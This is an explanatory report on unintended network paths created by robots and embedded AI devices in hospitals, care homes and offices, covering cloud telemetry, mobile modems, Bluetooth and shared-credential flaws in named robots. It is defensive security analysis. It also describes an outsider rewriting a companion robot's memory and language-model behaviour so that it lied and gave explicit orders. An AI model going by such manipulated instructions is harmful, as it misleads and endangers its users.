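# Unintended network paths in buildings that house robots and other embedded AI systems

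## What an unintended network path is, and how building networks are laid out

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a Hookii robot lawnmower and found that its 4G modem reached the internet without using the owner's Wi-Fi. The owner's network controls could not filter that traffic, and the researchers found no documented way to switch the modem off.

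An unintended path is a chain of connections that lets a device reach a network, or lets someone on a network reach the device, contrary to the building's documented design. If a care home bought the same mower and its network plan showed the machine only on the garden Wi-Fi, the mower's modem would create an unintended path. Hospitals, care homes and offices house a growing number of devices that could have such paths, including some that move among people or watch over patients. An outsider who finds such a path may be able to reach cameras, motors and alarms. When an AI model controls a device, anyone who wants to limit what the system does needs to know which networks it can reach.

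### The devices, and where their models run

An embedded AI system is a physical device whose behaviour depends on an AI model running on the device or in the cloud (a company's computers elsewhere). Examples include a hospital delivery robot, a camera that recognises falls, and a patient monitor whose alarms come from a trained model. A thermostat that follows a fixed timetable does not qualify. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also lists smart assistants and toys with voice or chat features as AI devices, and either could arrive in a care home as a birthday present without IT staff being involved. The security company Recorded Future (2026) points out that robots like the delivery robot combine cameras, microphones, radios, a cloud link and moving parts in one machine; each radio is a possible connection.

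What a device needs the network for depends on where its model runs. *Agentic Edge AI*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes devices that do all their time-critical work (perceiving, deciding, moving) on their own processors and use the cloud only for heavy analysis, training large models and coordinating fleets. These devices keep working if the connection is cut. Other devices send images or sound to a model in the cloud and wait for an instruction, so a hospital that uses such a robot cannot close the connection without stopping it.

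The difference is not sharp, because a software update can change a model that runs on a device. Whoever controls the updates therefore also controls the device's behaviour, though more slowly. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) accordingly predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels behind a robot.

Much of the evidence about building networks concerns equipment without AI. It still applies here because cables and radios carry a robot's traffic in the same way as a heating controller's, and a robot's unintended path may well run through the heating controller.

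### The usual networks and who runs them

Most larger buildings have several networks, and different people are responsible for them. The usual arrangement is roughly as follows, though any building will differ from it somewhere.

| Network | Hospital | Care home | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | IT department | Manager, with the internet supplier | Tenant's IT department |
| Guest and public | IT department or a Wi-Fi provider | Internet supplier | Tenant or landlord |
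| Medical or nurse-call | Clinical engineers and equipment makers | Nurse-call installer | Rarely present |
| Building control | Estates department and its contractor | Heating, lift and alarm contractors | Landlord or managing agent |
| Contractors' links | Each maker or contractor | Each contractor | Each contractor, often hired by the landlord |

Building control means the building management system (BMS), the computers and controllers that run heating, cooling, lifts, doors, lighting and alarms. Many of the controllers communicate using BACnet, a common protocol whose original version has no login or encryption. A contractor's link, or maintenance link, is a connection kept so that a manufacturer or contractor can monitor, repair or update equipment remotely.

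The names of these networks can be misleading. NHS England's *How to set up Wi-Fi* requires at least three wireless networks at each site of the English health service. The corporate network is for staff who use patient records, and the public one is for patients and visitors. The guest network is for business visitors and for clinical staff whose devices don't meet the corporate network's security specification. Someone planning a robot's access who assumed that "guest" meant only outsiders would overlook these staff. Under a separate NHS England standard, network names should distinguish staff, "clinical or IoT" and visitor services. IoT, the internet of things, is the general term for connected equipment other than ordinary computers and phones.

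Care homes have fewer specialists to draw on. In guidance issued during the Covid pandemic, NHS England told care home managers that their internet supplier would advise on the equipment they needed, so in practice the supplier can end up designing the network. Telecoms4Business (2025), a firm that sells such installations, says a home's Wi-Fi has to carry care records, staff handhelds, phones, nurse-call links, security cameras, smart televisions and residents' own devices. It offers to separate residents, guests and staff, but leaves open where the nurse-call system and the cameras would go. A sales page is weak evidence of how care homes in general are wired, but its list of things sharing one connection is plausible.

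Segmentation means dividing a network into parts and limiting what may pass between them. It is usually done with a virtual local area network (VLAN), a setting in the switches that makes one set of wiring behave like several, and rarely with separate cables. But a VLAN needs rules at its edge, or traffic gets routed from one part to the next. SC Media reported on an audit of a US veterans' facility where eight network segments, holding 26 medical computers or devices, had no such rules. The auditors concluded that any user on the network could reach those machines.

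That lapse was not isolated. The US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) inspects information security at the department's hospitals. Its *Inspection of Information Security at the VA Saginaw Healthcare System in Michigan* (2026) describes a spring 2025 visit to a hospital that the inspectors thought generally well run. But staff had not put all networked medical devices behind segment boundaries, had not scanned every network segment for weaknesses, and did not always verify the identity of vendors and contractors before giving them access. The hospital had fixed all three problems by February 2026. VA OIG closed a similar recommendation on segmentation at a second hospital, in Battle Creek, in May 2025. These hospitals have national rules and outside inspectors, so it would be surprising if a forty-bed care home did better.

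### How separate networks come to be joined

Building controls originally ran on their own networks. *BACnet Wide Area Network Security Threat Assessment* (Holmberg, 2003), a report for the US standards institute NIST, described the typical installation at the time as a dedicated network with one operator's terminal in the facility manager's office and no link to the internet or the office network. Fire systems had their own wiring and connected to the other systems only at the highest level of controller, so that the BMS could read their status. Even then, some buildings had modems attached to controllers, which Holmberg called "back doors".

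Building controls lost their isolation because connecting them had advantages. Holmberg wrote that sharing the office network made controls cheaper to install and maintain, and that an internet connection let owners run several buildings from one place and let energy firms, equipment makers and security contractors offer services remotely. Owners who wanted central control of several buildings increasingly used existing cables. In *Enemies at the Gate*, an article from the same year, Holmberg (2003) described an industry moving to a shared IT network with connections to off-site business partners. These accounts are more than twenty years old and are weak evidence about any building today, but the trend continued as Holmberg expected. In their 2025 guidance, *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre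 (NCSC) and partner agencies in six other countries wrote that most modern operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment, is no longer isolated by default. The guidance is chiefly for industrial operators, whose systems are larger than a BMS, but the same problems apply to both.

Unintended network paths often arise because they are convenient. NHS England's *Wireless infrastructure* notes that the vast majority of hospitals were built before anyone planned for wireless coverage, and that some have materials and layouts that block it. It also mentions medical equipment that depends on a commercial 4G signal to send and receive data. A mobile connection saves the person installing a device a long conversation with the IT department, but its traffic never passes through the department's firewall.

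Contractors can also create unintended paths. Suppose a heating firm fits a router for remote support, loses the contract three years later and leaves the router on the plant-room wall. The new firm installs its own, so the building now has two ways in, and perhaps nobody on site knows what the older router does. The NCSC guidance warns about several elements of this example: contracts that demand round-the-clock remote access, duplicate routes for different suppliers, 4G modems inside equipment that third parties install, and knowledge of the system that exists only in the heads of experienced staff. On shared sites, NHS England notes, a supplier may also need access to the network while working for a partner organisation that has no contract with the network's owner.

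### Paths as a graph

A building's network can be drawn as a diagram in which every device, including phones, controllers and servers, is a point, and so is the internet. An arrow runs from one point to another wherever data can pass directly from the first to the second. *A* is the set of arrows that exist in the building, and *D* is the set that appear in its documents. Data can get from *x* to *y* if arrows in *A* lead there, either directly or through other points.

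A design also implies a list *P* of permitted pairs, each a starting point and an end point it may send data to, by any route. An unintended path is a route through *A* whose start and end are not a pair in *P*.

An unintended path can arise in two ways. The more obvious is that an arrow exists in *A* but is missing from *D*, such as an undocumented modem. Radio links are a frequent cause. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* warns that an unsecured radio link may be absent from the network diagrams and still form part of the network's outer edge. The less obvious way is that every step is documented and has a good reason behind it, but nobody has followed the arrows to the end.

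A chain of this sort can form with the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested. The robot communicates by Bluetooth and reaches its maker's cloud service only through a phone app. An office might bar robots from its Wi-Fi but allow the cleaner's phone to use the staff Wi-Fi, which gives phones internet access. Data could then pass between the robot and the cloud through the phone without breaking either rule, even though the office meant to prevent that connection.

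Firewall rules miss this path because a typical rule checks the source and destination of one connection at a time. The robot's Bluetooth connection ends at the phone, which opens a new connection over Wi-Fi using its own address. To the firewall, this is a phone using an internet service. A rule against the robot never applies because no traffic with the robot's address reaches the firewall.

In the drawing, an arrow into a device and an arrow out of it make a route only if something on the device passes data along. The phone app does this by design. An office computer that can open both email and the heating controls does so only if someone installs remote-control software on it or takes it over. A graph of possible flows therefore shows the most that could happen, which is what a defender wants to know, but a line on it does not prove that anything has travelled that way.

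Segmentation matters because a single connection between two segments can open many paths. Suppose an office segment has 300 machines and a medical segment has 40, with free movement inside each and no connection between them. If one office machine is then allowed to reach one medical device, and the machines along the way can be made to relay, each of the 300 can reach each of the 40. That one connection adds 12,000 reachable pairs, and removing it eliminates them all.

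For remote support, the NCSC recommends a chain in which the outside engineer connects to a guarded intermediary, which relays the session to the equipment and keeps a record. This route has the same shape as the robot's route through the phone, but somebody decided on it, and the pair is in *P*. Being unintended and being dangerous are separate properties, so a documented maintenance link that is always open can be worse than a forgotten cable to a printer.

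The weak spot in the definition is *D*, which assumes that the building has documents and that they are right. IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance on how OT can build a ‘definitive record’* (2025) cites a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which only 42% of 620 IT and security practitioners said their organisation had an asset inventory programme, meaning a maintained list of the points but not necessarily the arrows. Where a list exists, it may be out of date. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Northern Arizona VA Healthcare System Faces Cybersecurity Audit* reports that inspectors found almost twice as many devices on a hospital system's network as in the official record. Staff apparently knew the true number and had not updated the entry, but a newcomer working from the record would have missed nearly half the devices.

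People can also disagree about what the design requires. In another inspection, VA OIG named devices that lacked the required isolation, and the department's chief information officer replied that they did not meet the definition of devices that needed it. A network scan can't settle that kind of dispute. When the documents don't mention a connection, it is sensible to treat it as unintended, since the NCSC asks for a recorded and approved business case for every connection. In a building with poor records, this will flag many harmless connections because they were never properly documented.

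### Inward and outward paths

An inward path lets someone elsewhere reach the device. One example is a management page that anyone on the internet can open, which the Isle of Man centre warns owners of AI devices about. An outward path lets the device reach something elsewhere, as when the mower's modem sends data to its maker.

Connections that start outside the network and those that start inside need different defences. Firewalls commonly refuse the first kind and allow the second. For operational technology, the NCSC goes further and says every connection should start from inside, so that no entry point is left open to incoming connections. Neither measure stops a device inside the network from starting a connection itself. The usual control for that is an outbound allow-list, a rule that lets a device contact only named destinations.

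A connection that starts inside the building usually carries data both ways. Once a robot has opened a connection to its maker's cloud, replies come back along it, and a reply can be a command. Only special arrangements, such as a data diode (hardware that physically passes data one way), remove the return path.

According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a hobbyist in 2026 built an app to drive a DJI robot vacuum with a game controller and discovered that DJI's cloud service accepted that machine's credentials as valid for many others. The hobbyist could access live camera pictures, sound and floor plans from roughly 7,000 homes and other premises in more than 20 countries. (TechSpot puts the number of devices above 10,000.) The access went through DJI's cloud, over connections of a kind that owners' routers normally allow, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections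 would not have prevented it.

### What exists, what is exploitable, and what someone has exploited

Reports about insecure devices tend to conflate whether a path exists, whether it can be exploited, and whether someone has exploited it. The DJI vacuums illustrate the difference. DJI intended them to have a link to the cloud, but a flaw in how the cloud service checked identity made that link exploitable. The hobbyist then exploited it without having set out to. After DJI learned of the flaw and fixed it, the link still existed but could no longer be abused in that way.

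Most findings establish less than this. The veterans' facility with the 26 unprotected machines had connections that should not have been there. Whether an intruder could have exploited them depended on the machines, which the auditors called "potentially vulnerable". The finding does not show whether anyone tried.

Different kinds of documents provide different evidence. An incident report can prove that someone used a path at least once in a real building. It is the strongest evidence of harm, but it is often vague about the route because victims may not know it or may not want to publish it. An official inspection can prove that a weakness existed on the day of the visit, but the public version may also leave out the details. VA OIG withheld its detailed findings on Saginaw because US law protects sensitive information about the department's systems.

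A penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, can prove that a path is exploitable under the conditions of the test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported 38 vulnerabilities in three robots, using an AI tool supervised by a human operator. They caution that laboratory conditions may not match real ones. Two of the 38 came from reading program code, with no working demonstration, and one finding, a leak of another company's product data, appeared only once. Several of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, the firm that develops the tool, so they have an interest in it looking effective. The demonstrated flaws are still real, but the total of 38 also includes flaws that were only inferred.

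A vulnerability record is an entry in a public catalogue, usually under a CVE number, that identifies one flaw in one product. A typical entry, GCVE's *CVE-2024-12079* (2025), covers Ecovacs lawnmowers that stored their anti-theft PIN unencrypted. It lists the state of exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), which means that a demonstration exists but not that attacks are known. A thief has to steal the mower before using the flaw, so the entry doesn't describe a network path. Even if a flaw works over a network, you can't tell from the record whether a given building has the product or whether anything in the building can reach it. The lack of a record is also little evidence that a product has no flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request CVE numbers for any of their 38 findings because they thought the system does little to get products fixed.

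Internet scanning services continually probe public addresses and index the devices that respond. A hit proves that a device was reachable from the internet at that moment. The NCSC advises treating any such device as at risk, then asking whether its designers meant it to face the internet, how long it has done so, what protects it and what else it connects to. The scan doesn't show any of this. Scans also miss devices that only make outgoing connections, because these don't respond to probes. An organisation that scans its own addresses will not find a mobile modem on its premises, because the modem's address belongs to the phone company.

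## Connections the device brings with it: cloud links, mobile modems and Bluetooth

A robot can add network connections to a building before anyone on site has configured anything. Many robots contact their maker's servers soon after they start, many have Bluetooth so that the owner can set them up from a phone, and some contain a mobile modem. The sales brochure may well mention these features, but a care home manager who reads that a robot works with an app is unlikely to tell the internet supplier, so the connection never gets onto the network plan.

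### Cloud links: what the Unitree G1 sends

Makers use cloud links to deliver updates, diagnose faults and, on some robots, run part of the AI. One of the most detailed public accounts of such a link concerns the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Alias Robotics, the security firm behind the lawnmower tests, examined a G1 in 2025. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes the work at length. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also wrote a brief summarising it with two outside researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre.

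The G1 encrypts its messages, so someone watching the building's network would learn only which server it contacted and how much it sent. The researchers controlled the robot, so they could read each message just before the robot encrypted it. They recorded ten minutes of traffic on 9 September 2025. Within about five seconds of start-up, two programs on the robot opened connections to servers that, according to Mayoral-Vilches, are in China. One program reported the robot's condition, and the other managed software updates and could receive commands.

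Each condition report was about 4.5 kilobytes, and the robot was set to send one every 300 seconds. These reports are telemetry, which is data about a device's state or surroundings that the device automatically sends to its maker or operator. The researchers also listed the data that circulates inside the robot, and that list is longer.

| Data | In the captured reports? | What else the researchers found on the robot |
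|---|---|---|
| Battery, joints, orientation, processor load, list of running programs | Yes | |
| Sound | No | Two microphones feeding a continuous internal stream |
| Video | No | An internal camera stream, and software for Amazon's video-streaming service |
| Maps and location | No | Laser-scanner maps and satellite positions on internal streams |

The last column lists what the G1 has the equipment to send, but doesn't show that the robot sent any of it. The brief says the inspection was too limited to confirm the surveillance it describes. In the longer report, Mayoral-Vilches lists audio and visual data among the things the robot transmits, but the sample message he prints contains neither.

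The data rates need similar care. Both documents give about 1.03 megabits per second to the main server and 0.39 to the other, and Mayoral-Vilches calls these rates continuous. He also gives totals for the ten minutes: 187,378 bytes to the main server and 27,301 to the other. The first total works out as follows:

187,378 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,500 bits per second

That is about a four-hundredth of the stated rate. At a constant 1.03 megabits per second, the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes in that time. The higher figure is probably the rate during the brief moments when the robot was sending data.

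The average rate limits what these two connections can have carried. Even poor video takes a hundred kilobits per second or more, and an ordinary mobile phone call takes roughly ten, so the G1 can't have been streaming live video over them during the recording, and continuous speech would barely have fitted. A few still pictures would have fitted easily. Two or three condition reports come to less than 15 kilobytes, which leaves most of the 187 kilobytes unexplained. The totals also exclude the robot's voice-chat program, which connects to a different server and would be the natural route for anything people say to it. Ten minutes with one robot is too small a sample to establish what a G1 sends over a working week in a hospital.

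An owner could easily miss all this. The programs start by themselves and reconnect after an interruption, and a supervising program restarts them if someone stops them. Mayoral-Vilches found no consent screen, no way to opt out and no light or sound to show that the microphones were on. The settings that name the servers are in encrypted files. An IT department that checked its firewall logs would see an encrypted outgoing connection to an unfamiliar server, which looks the same as a routine update check.

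According to the brief, the G1's internal streams are unencrypted and reach the local network, so another device on the same part of that network could pick up the robot's sound and video just by listening, without using Unitree's cloud. For some buildings, this may be a more serious problem than the cloud link. Whether a visitor's laptop could do this depends on which Wi-Fi network the building's staff have put the robot on.

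The researchers also installed their own AI security tool on the G1's processor to see what a hostile program could do from there. The tool mapped the robot's outside connections and found credentials for Unitree's servers that other programs on the robot could read. The message server rejected an anonymous login. The team prepared sessions that would have used the robot's own credentials but, according to the brief, did not run them for ethical reasons. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that a program running on a robot has the same outside connections as the robot. It falls well short of demonstrating the "autonomous cyber warfare" that Mayoral-Vilches writes about.

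Alias sells security products for robots, and the longer report concludes that only defensive AI can protect against machines like the G1, which is a reason to judge its measurements separately from its language. The firm also gave Unitree some credit, grading the G1's security B+ and calling its design probably the most elaborate it had seen in a commercial robot. The comparison behind that praise lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets, but the same report describes an encryption key that every G1 shares, so the grade deserves little weight either way. No other team appears to have published a repeat of the traffic recording. It is easy to believe that the G1 sends regular condition reports, since many connected machines do, but the claim that it covertly records its surroundings for Unitree remains an inference.

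In a public statement on 29 September 2025, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Unitree acknowledged "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues", said it had completed most of the fixes and promised to release them soon. The quoted passage doesn't mention telemetry or a way to switch it off. In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to put the robots on isolated Wi-Fi and block their connections to the telemetry servers at the firewall. He wrote that disconnecting a G1 from every network would be more reliable but would prevent many of the uses people buy it for.

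### Mobile modems: the Hookii lawnmower

A firewall can't block traffic that leaves by a mobile modem. A modem makes sense in a lawnmower because the far end of a garden often has no Wi-Fi. The Hookii Neomow, the mower with a modem that owners had no documented way to switch off, shows what such a link might carry past the building's controls.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded one session in which the mower sent 566,669 bytes unencrypted, including its position every 30 seconds and a short status message every five. The mower also held more than eight gigabytes of data, including camera pictures and a three-dimensional map of the property with its boundaries. Most of this data was stored on the mower, and the researchers did not show that all of it had been sent. They did find a log of more than 20 attempts in under a minute to upload files to the maker. The paper does not divide its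 traffic totals between Wi-Fi and the modem, so it is a reasonable guess, though not a finding, that a mower barred from the Wi-Fi would send the same data over the modem.

To find the modem, an owner would have to read the specification closely or open the case. Other robots may have modems too. Mayoral-Vilches's reconstruction of the Unitree G1's start-up list includes a script named for checking a SIM card's settings. That suggests the software can use a mobile connection, though the name doesn't prove that any particular G1 contains a modem.

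The modem was one of nine flaws in the mower, and another affected far more machines. A device normally identifies itself to its maker's cloud with its own credentials, so a thief who extracts them can impersonate only that device. Hookii had put the same credentials in every mower. The server that passed messages between the mowers and the company also had an administrator account with its factory-default login. Using the shared credentials and the default login, the researchers listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. They don't report steering anyone else's mower, and they didn't test whether they could control all 267 at once.

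The researchers also saw that an outside computer had stayed connected to Hookii's message server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes, which may have been real misuse. They could trace the computer to an internet provider in Slovenia but not to a person. It could have belonged to an intruder, another researcher or a contractor doing legitimate work.

A care home with one of these mowers could not have prevented this by rearranging its own network, because the route ran from somebody else's mower to Hookii's server, and from there to the mower in the care home's garden. Only Hookii could close it, by giving each mower its own credentials and securing the server. The researchers reported the flaws to all three makers in their study before publishing, and withheld details because patches were still pending. Hypershell, which makes a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, replied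 that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions".

### How an AI tool found the flaws

The March 2026 study covered three consumer robots: the Hookii mower (9 flaws), the Hypershell exoskeleton (12) and the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner (17). Its AI tool, CAI, started with only each product's name. CAI then looked for the robot's network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and wrote demonstrations where it could. It found the flaws with the help of a human operator, who guided the work and stepped in for safety when a test spilled over into a maker's cloud.

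The work took about seven hours in total. The researchers estimate that human experts would have needed 33 hours, but they say the times are approximate and not controlled measurements. The count of 38 findings is also generous, because it includes the undemonstrated flaws, two findings about privacy law, two about outdated software and one inferred from a chip's default settings. The researchers assigned the severity scores themselves and rated 30 of the 38 high or critical.

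The best check on the study comes from a separate human team that examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. That supports the findings but also makes the AI's advantage look smaller than it does in the study's main comparison. There is no such check for the mower or the window cleaner.

Two other cases suggest that AI tools make such products easier to study. Fortune (2026) reported that Sammy Azdoufal, the engineer who accidentally gained access to thousands of DJI vacuums, had used an AI coding assistant to work out how his own vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a December 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known past bugs in program code without hints. A maker of window-cleaning robots could once assume that nobody with the right skills would bother to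 study its product. With these tools, a curious person may need only an afternoon to do so, and the building's owner has to plan for that.

### Bluetooth: a way in from the car park

A new robot usually has no keyboard for typing in a Wi-Fi password, so the owner's phone connects to it directly over Bluetooth and sends it the network's name and password. Some robots also take everyday commands over Bluetooth.

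Because the phone and the robot communicate directly, the traffic doesn't pass through the building's switches or firewall, and the usual monitoring tools don't record it. The signal also carries beyond the building's walls. The data sheet for the radio in the HOBOT window cleaner gives a range of about 70 metres, which would reach the car park and the building across the street from many offices.

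The HOBOT accepted a connection from any device in range, without a password or the owner's approval. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues confirmed 16 commands that worked this way, including some that drive its motors. They warn that someone could switch off the suction while the robot was clinging to a window. They didn't try this, but the commands they tested make the danger credible. The Hypershell exoskeleton also accepted any nearby connection. They warn that an error might reverse its motors' settings while a person was wearing it, but they didn't demonstrate this either.

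Unitree's robots have had Bluetooth security problems twice. Makris and Finisterre, the outside researchers who joined the G1 brief, reported the earlier flaw to the company in May 2025. It affected two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. All four share firmware (a device's built-in software), according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The robots all used the same keys to protect Bluetooth set-up, so anyone who knew the keys could pass as an authorised user of any of them. A mistake in the Wi-Fi set-up then gave that person full control.

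IEEE Spectrum reported that Unitree stopped answering in July 2025, and the researchers went public on 20 September. They had dealt with the company before, when Makris found a remote-access service preinstalled on another of its robot dogs, the Go1. Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2 and had not replied to his warnings.

There is some evidence from outside this small circle of researchers, though less than the publicity suggests. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) shows a picture from the video maker Benn Jordan of commands running on one of the dogs through its Wi-Fi set-up, which looks like a reproduction of the same flaw. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, who have no evident link to Alias, presented their own attacks on Unitree's Bluetooth, long-range radio and cloud services at an event of the Chaos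 Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. According to their summary, a cloud flaw let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. If so, an attacker would not have needed to be within Bluetooth range.

Olivier Laflamme reported the first of the later problems on 27 August 2026, after spending about three months on the Unitree G1. He found that someone within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. The attack required a combination of weaknesses. The robot responded to an initial connection request from any nearby device. A key held in Unitree's cloud was supposed to stop strangers from going further, but the cloud service gave that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Errors in the robot's set-up software then allowed the attacker to take full control.

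Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that an attacker could also make the robot join a Wi-Fi network of the attacker's choosing. A robot in a hospital corridor could then exchange data with a laptop in the car park without the exchange appearing in the hospital's own network records.

Makris and Finisterre predicted in 2025 that a compromised robot could infect others nearby without the owner doing anything, but their published demonstration only restarted a robot. Laflamme later made one G1 compromise another in a test with two robots in one room. This proves that robot-to-robot infection is possible, but it is weak evidence that an infection would spread through a warehouse of 40 robots with different firmware versions and shelving between them. Nobody has reported such an outbreak.

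Accounts differ on which robots were vulnerable. Paganini refers to any G1 within range. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) more carefully limits the findings to the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the ordinary G1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, covers EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2.

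Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The check blocked the exact method he had used to get from one robot to the next, but it did not stop people whose accounts were already linked to a robot or anyone who had obtained its key earlier. In an office, that could include a former employee whom nobody had removed from the app. The flaws in the robot itself needed new firmware, and in late August The Hacker News could not confirm that a fixed version existed. By December, Modern Robotics & A.I. was reporting that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked this.

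Laflamme's work is not entirely independent of the earlier research, since Alias listed him as an outside collaborator on its March 2026 study. Unitree provided better confirmation by paying him $5,000 for the two flaws he reported and changing its service. He called the company's cooperation close to ideal. Makris and Finisterre probably would not have said that a year earlier, so its cooperation seems to have improved.

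Laflamme's other flaw worked without Bluetooth, through a cable or the G1's own Wi-Fi network, which the robot broadcasts for other devices to join. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that this makes the robot a router too. Such a network is easy to overlook, because the building's staff didn't install it and their wireless equipment doesn't manage it. It can also be poorly secured. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a Spanish advisory on the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone connected to that robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, watch through its cameras and steer it. The advisory listed no fix.

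### Shared cloud accounts: one customer's key, many customers' robots

A cloud service has to establish who is contacting it, and then which devices that person or machine may control. Several robot makers have done the first properly but neglected the second, as in the release of G1 keys to any account holder. DJI made the same mistake in the cloud service for its vacuums, and two more cases followed in 2026.

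A Shark robot vacuum identifies itself to its maker's service, which runs on Amazon's cloud, with a certificate stored on the vacuum. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the maker, SharkNinja, had not limited each certificate to its own vacuum. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, someone with a certificate taken from one vacuum could send commands to others served from the same Amazon region, and those vacuums would run them with full control of the machine.

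tokay0 tested the method only on vacuums he had bought, and he opened the live camera on one of them. He then watched a single region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, of which 673,816 gave a reply associated with the command feature. Those replies suggest that many machines had the feature switched on. He did not take over any of them, and there is no public evidence that criminals did.

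As with DJI's vacuums, a firewall that blocks incoming connections would not have stopped the commands. A stranger could therefore control a vacuum inside the building, and what the vacuum could reach would depend on how well the owner had segmented the network. The flaw also exposed the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuums stored unencrypted. Someone within range of the Wi-Fi signal could use the password to join the network directly, even after the vacuum had been removed.

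SharkNinja repaired the flaw entirely in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install, but the repair was still slow. By tokay0's account, he reported the flaw on 1 March, SharkNinja acknowledged it on 12 March, and a promised completion date of 10 July passed without a fix. He published a few days later and recorded the flaw as patched on 20 July. SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the problem.

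In this case the researcher and the company agree that the fix worked, which is stronger evidence than the company's word alone. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that DJI told journalists it had already fixed its vacuum flaw. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed them thousands of vacuums still reporting in, including the one a journalist was reviewing. Malwarebytes sells security software, but its article also cites a test by South Korea's consumer watchdog, which doesn't. The watchdog examined six brands of robot vacuum and found serious flaws in three models from Chinese makers, one of which allowed a stranger to switch on the camera. Samsung and LG did well, so makers can avoid these mistakes, and buyers have some reason to ask which makers do.

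Azdoufal also uncovered the Energize Lab case. The company makes Eiliko, a small companion robot that talks with its owner using a large language model. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the technology site The Verge, Azdoufal could open 13 million stored conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. The service had also built profiles of its users from what they said, including more than 31,000 children. One profile described a 52-year-old woman as isolated and slow to trust her family. Similar details about a care home resident would be useful to a fraudster.

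To check the claim, a reporter for The Verge bought an Eiliko and spoke with it for ten minutes. Azdoufal produced the full transcript within minutes. He then changed the robot's stored memory and how its language model responded. The robot called the reporter by the wrong name, said the reporter's parents had died in a car crash and insisted the Earth was flat. Some safeguards held, and it still advised against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test it gave sexually explicit orders.

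Azdoufal said that an attacker could make the same kind of change to all 68,000 robots at once, but he demonstrated it on only one, with the owner's agreement. Stored conversations were accessible across the whole fleet, and a journalist with no commercial interest in robot security confirmed this for a newly bought robot.

In the Eiliko case, unlike the others, the outsider altered what the cloud service held. This changed the behaviour of a robot in someone's home without his breaking into the building's network or taking over the robot's processor. The traffic between the robot and its maker would have looked much as it did the day before, and an outbound allow-list would have permitted it because the robot was contacting the server it was supposed to contact. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure. The one control that worked for the owner was disconnecting the robot.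 Before the later test, Azdoufal had to ask the reporter to put it back online.

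## Building management systems: lifts, doors, heating and cooling

A companion robot like the Eiliko can keep its Wi-Fi off, but a hospital delivery robot has to use lifts and doors, and most have no arm to press buttons. It also needs a signal from the fire alarm so that it doesn't enter a lift or block an exit when the alarm sounds. Each of these jobs connects the robot to equipment that a different contractor installed, often years before anyone on site had thought about robots.

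### How a robot calls a lift

The simplest connection between a robot and a lift is a relay, an electrically operated switch, wired behind the lift's call button. The robot sends a radio signal, the relay closes, and the lift controller registers an ordinary button press. A robot connected this way can do about as much harm to the lift as a person pressing the button repeatedly. But the robot also needs information on whether the lift has come, whether the doors are fully open and whether the lift is in normal service, so installers often use a two-way data link.

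Some of the best public documentation of such links comes from Open-RMF, free software that lets robots of different makes share corridors, lifts and doors. It grew out of RoMi-H, a Singapore hospital project that included Changi General Hospital. The developers publish the code and the message formats, but readers can't tell from them how any one hospital has wired its lifts.

Suppose a robot is taking medicines from level 2 to level 5. Open-RMF has already planned the route. A fleet server, the computer the robot's maker uses to manage its machines, passes messages between Open-RMF and the robot. A lift adapter, a small program, translates Open-RMF's requests into the format that one make of lift accepts.

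| Step | What passes | Networks the step joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot to fleet server | The robot's position, now outside the lift | Hospital Wi-Fi and the server network, or the internet if the fleet server is in the cloud |
| 2. Fleet server to Open-RMF | The same position | The robot maker's system and the hospital's own |
| 3. Open-RMF to lift adapter | Lift name, floor, wanted door position, a session label | Often none, since both can run on one server |
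| 4. Lift adapter to lift controller | The request in the lift maker's format | The server network and building control, sometimes through the lift maker's cloud |
| 5. Lift controller to lift adapter | Current floor, doors, movement, operating mode | The same two as step 4, in the other direction |
| 6. Open-RMF to robot, through the fleet server | An instruction to enter | The same as steps 1 and 2, in the other direction |

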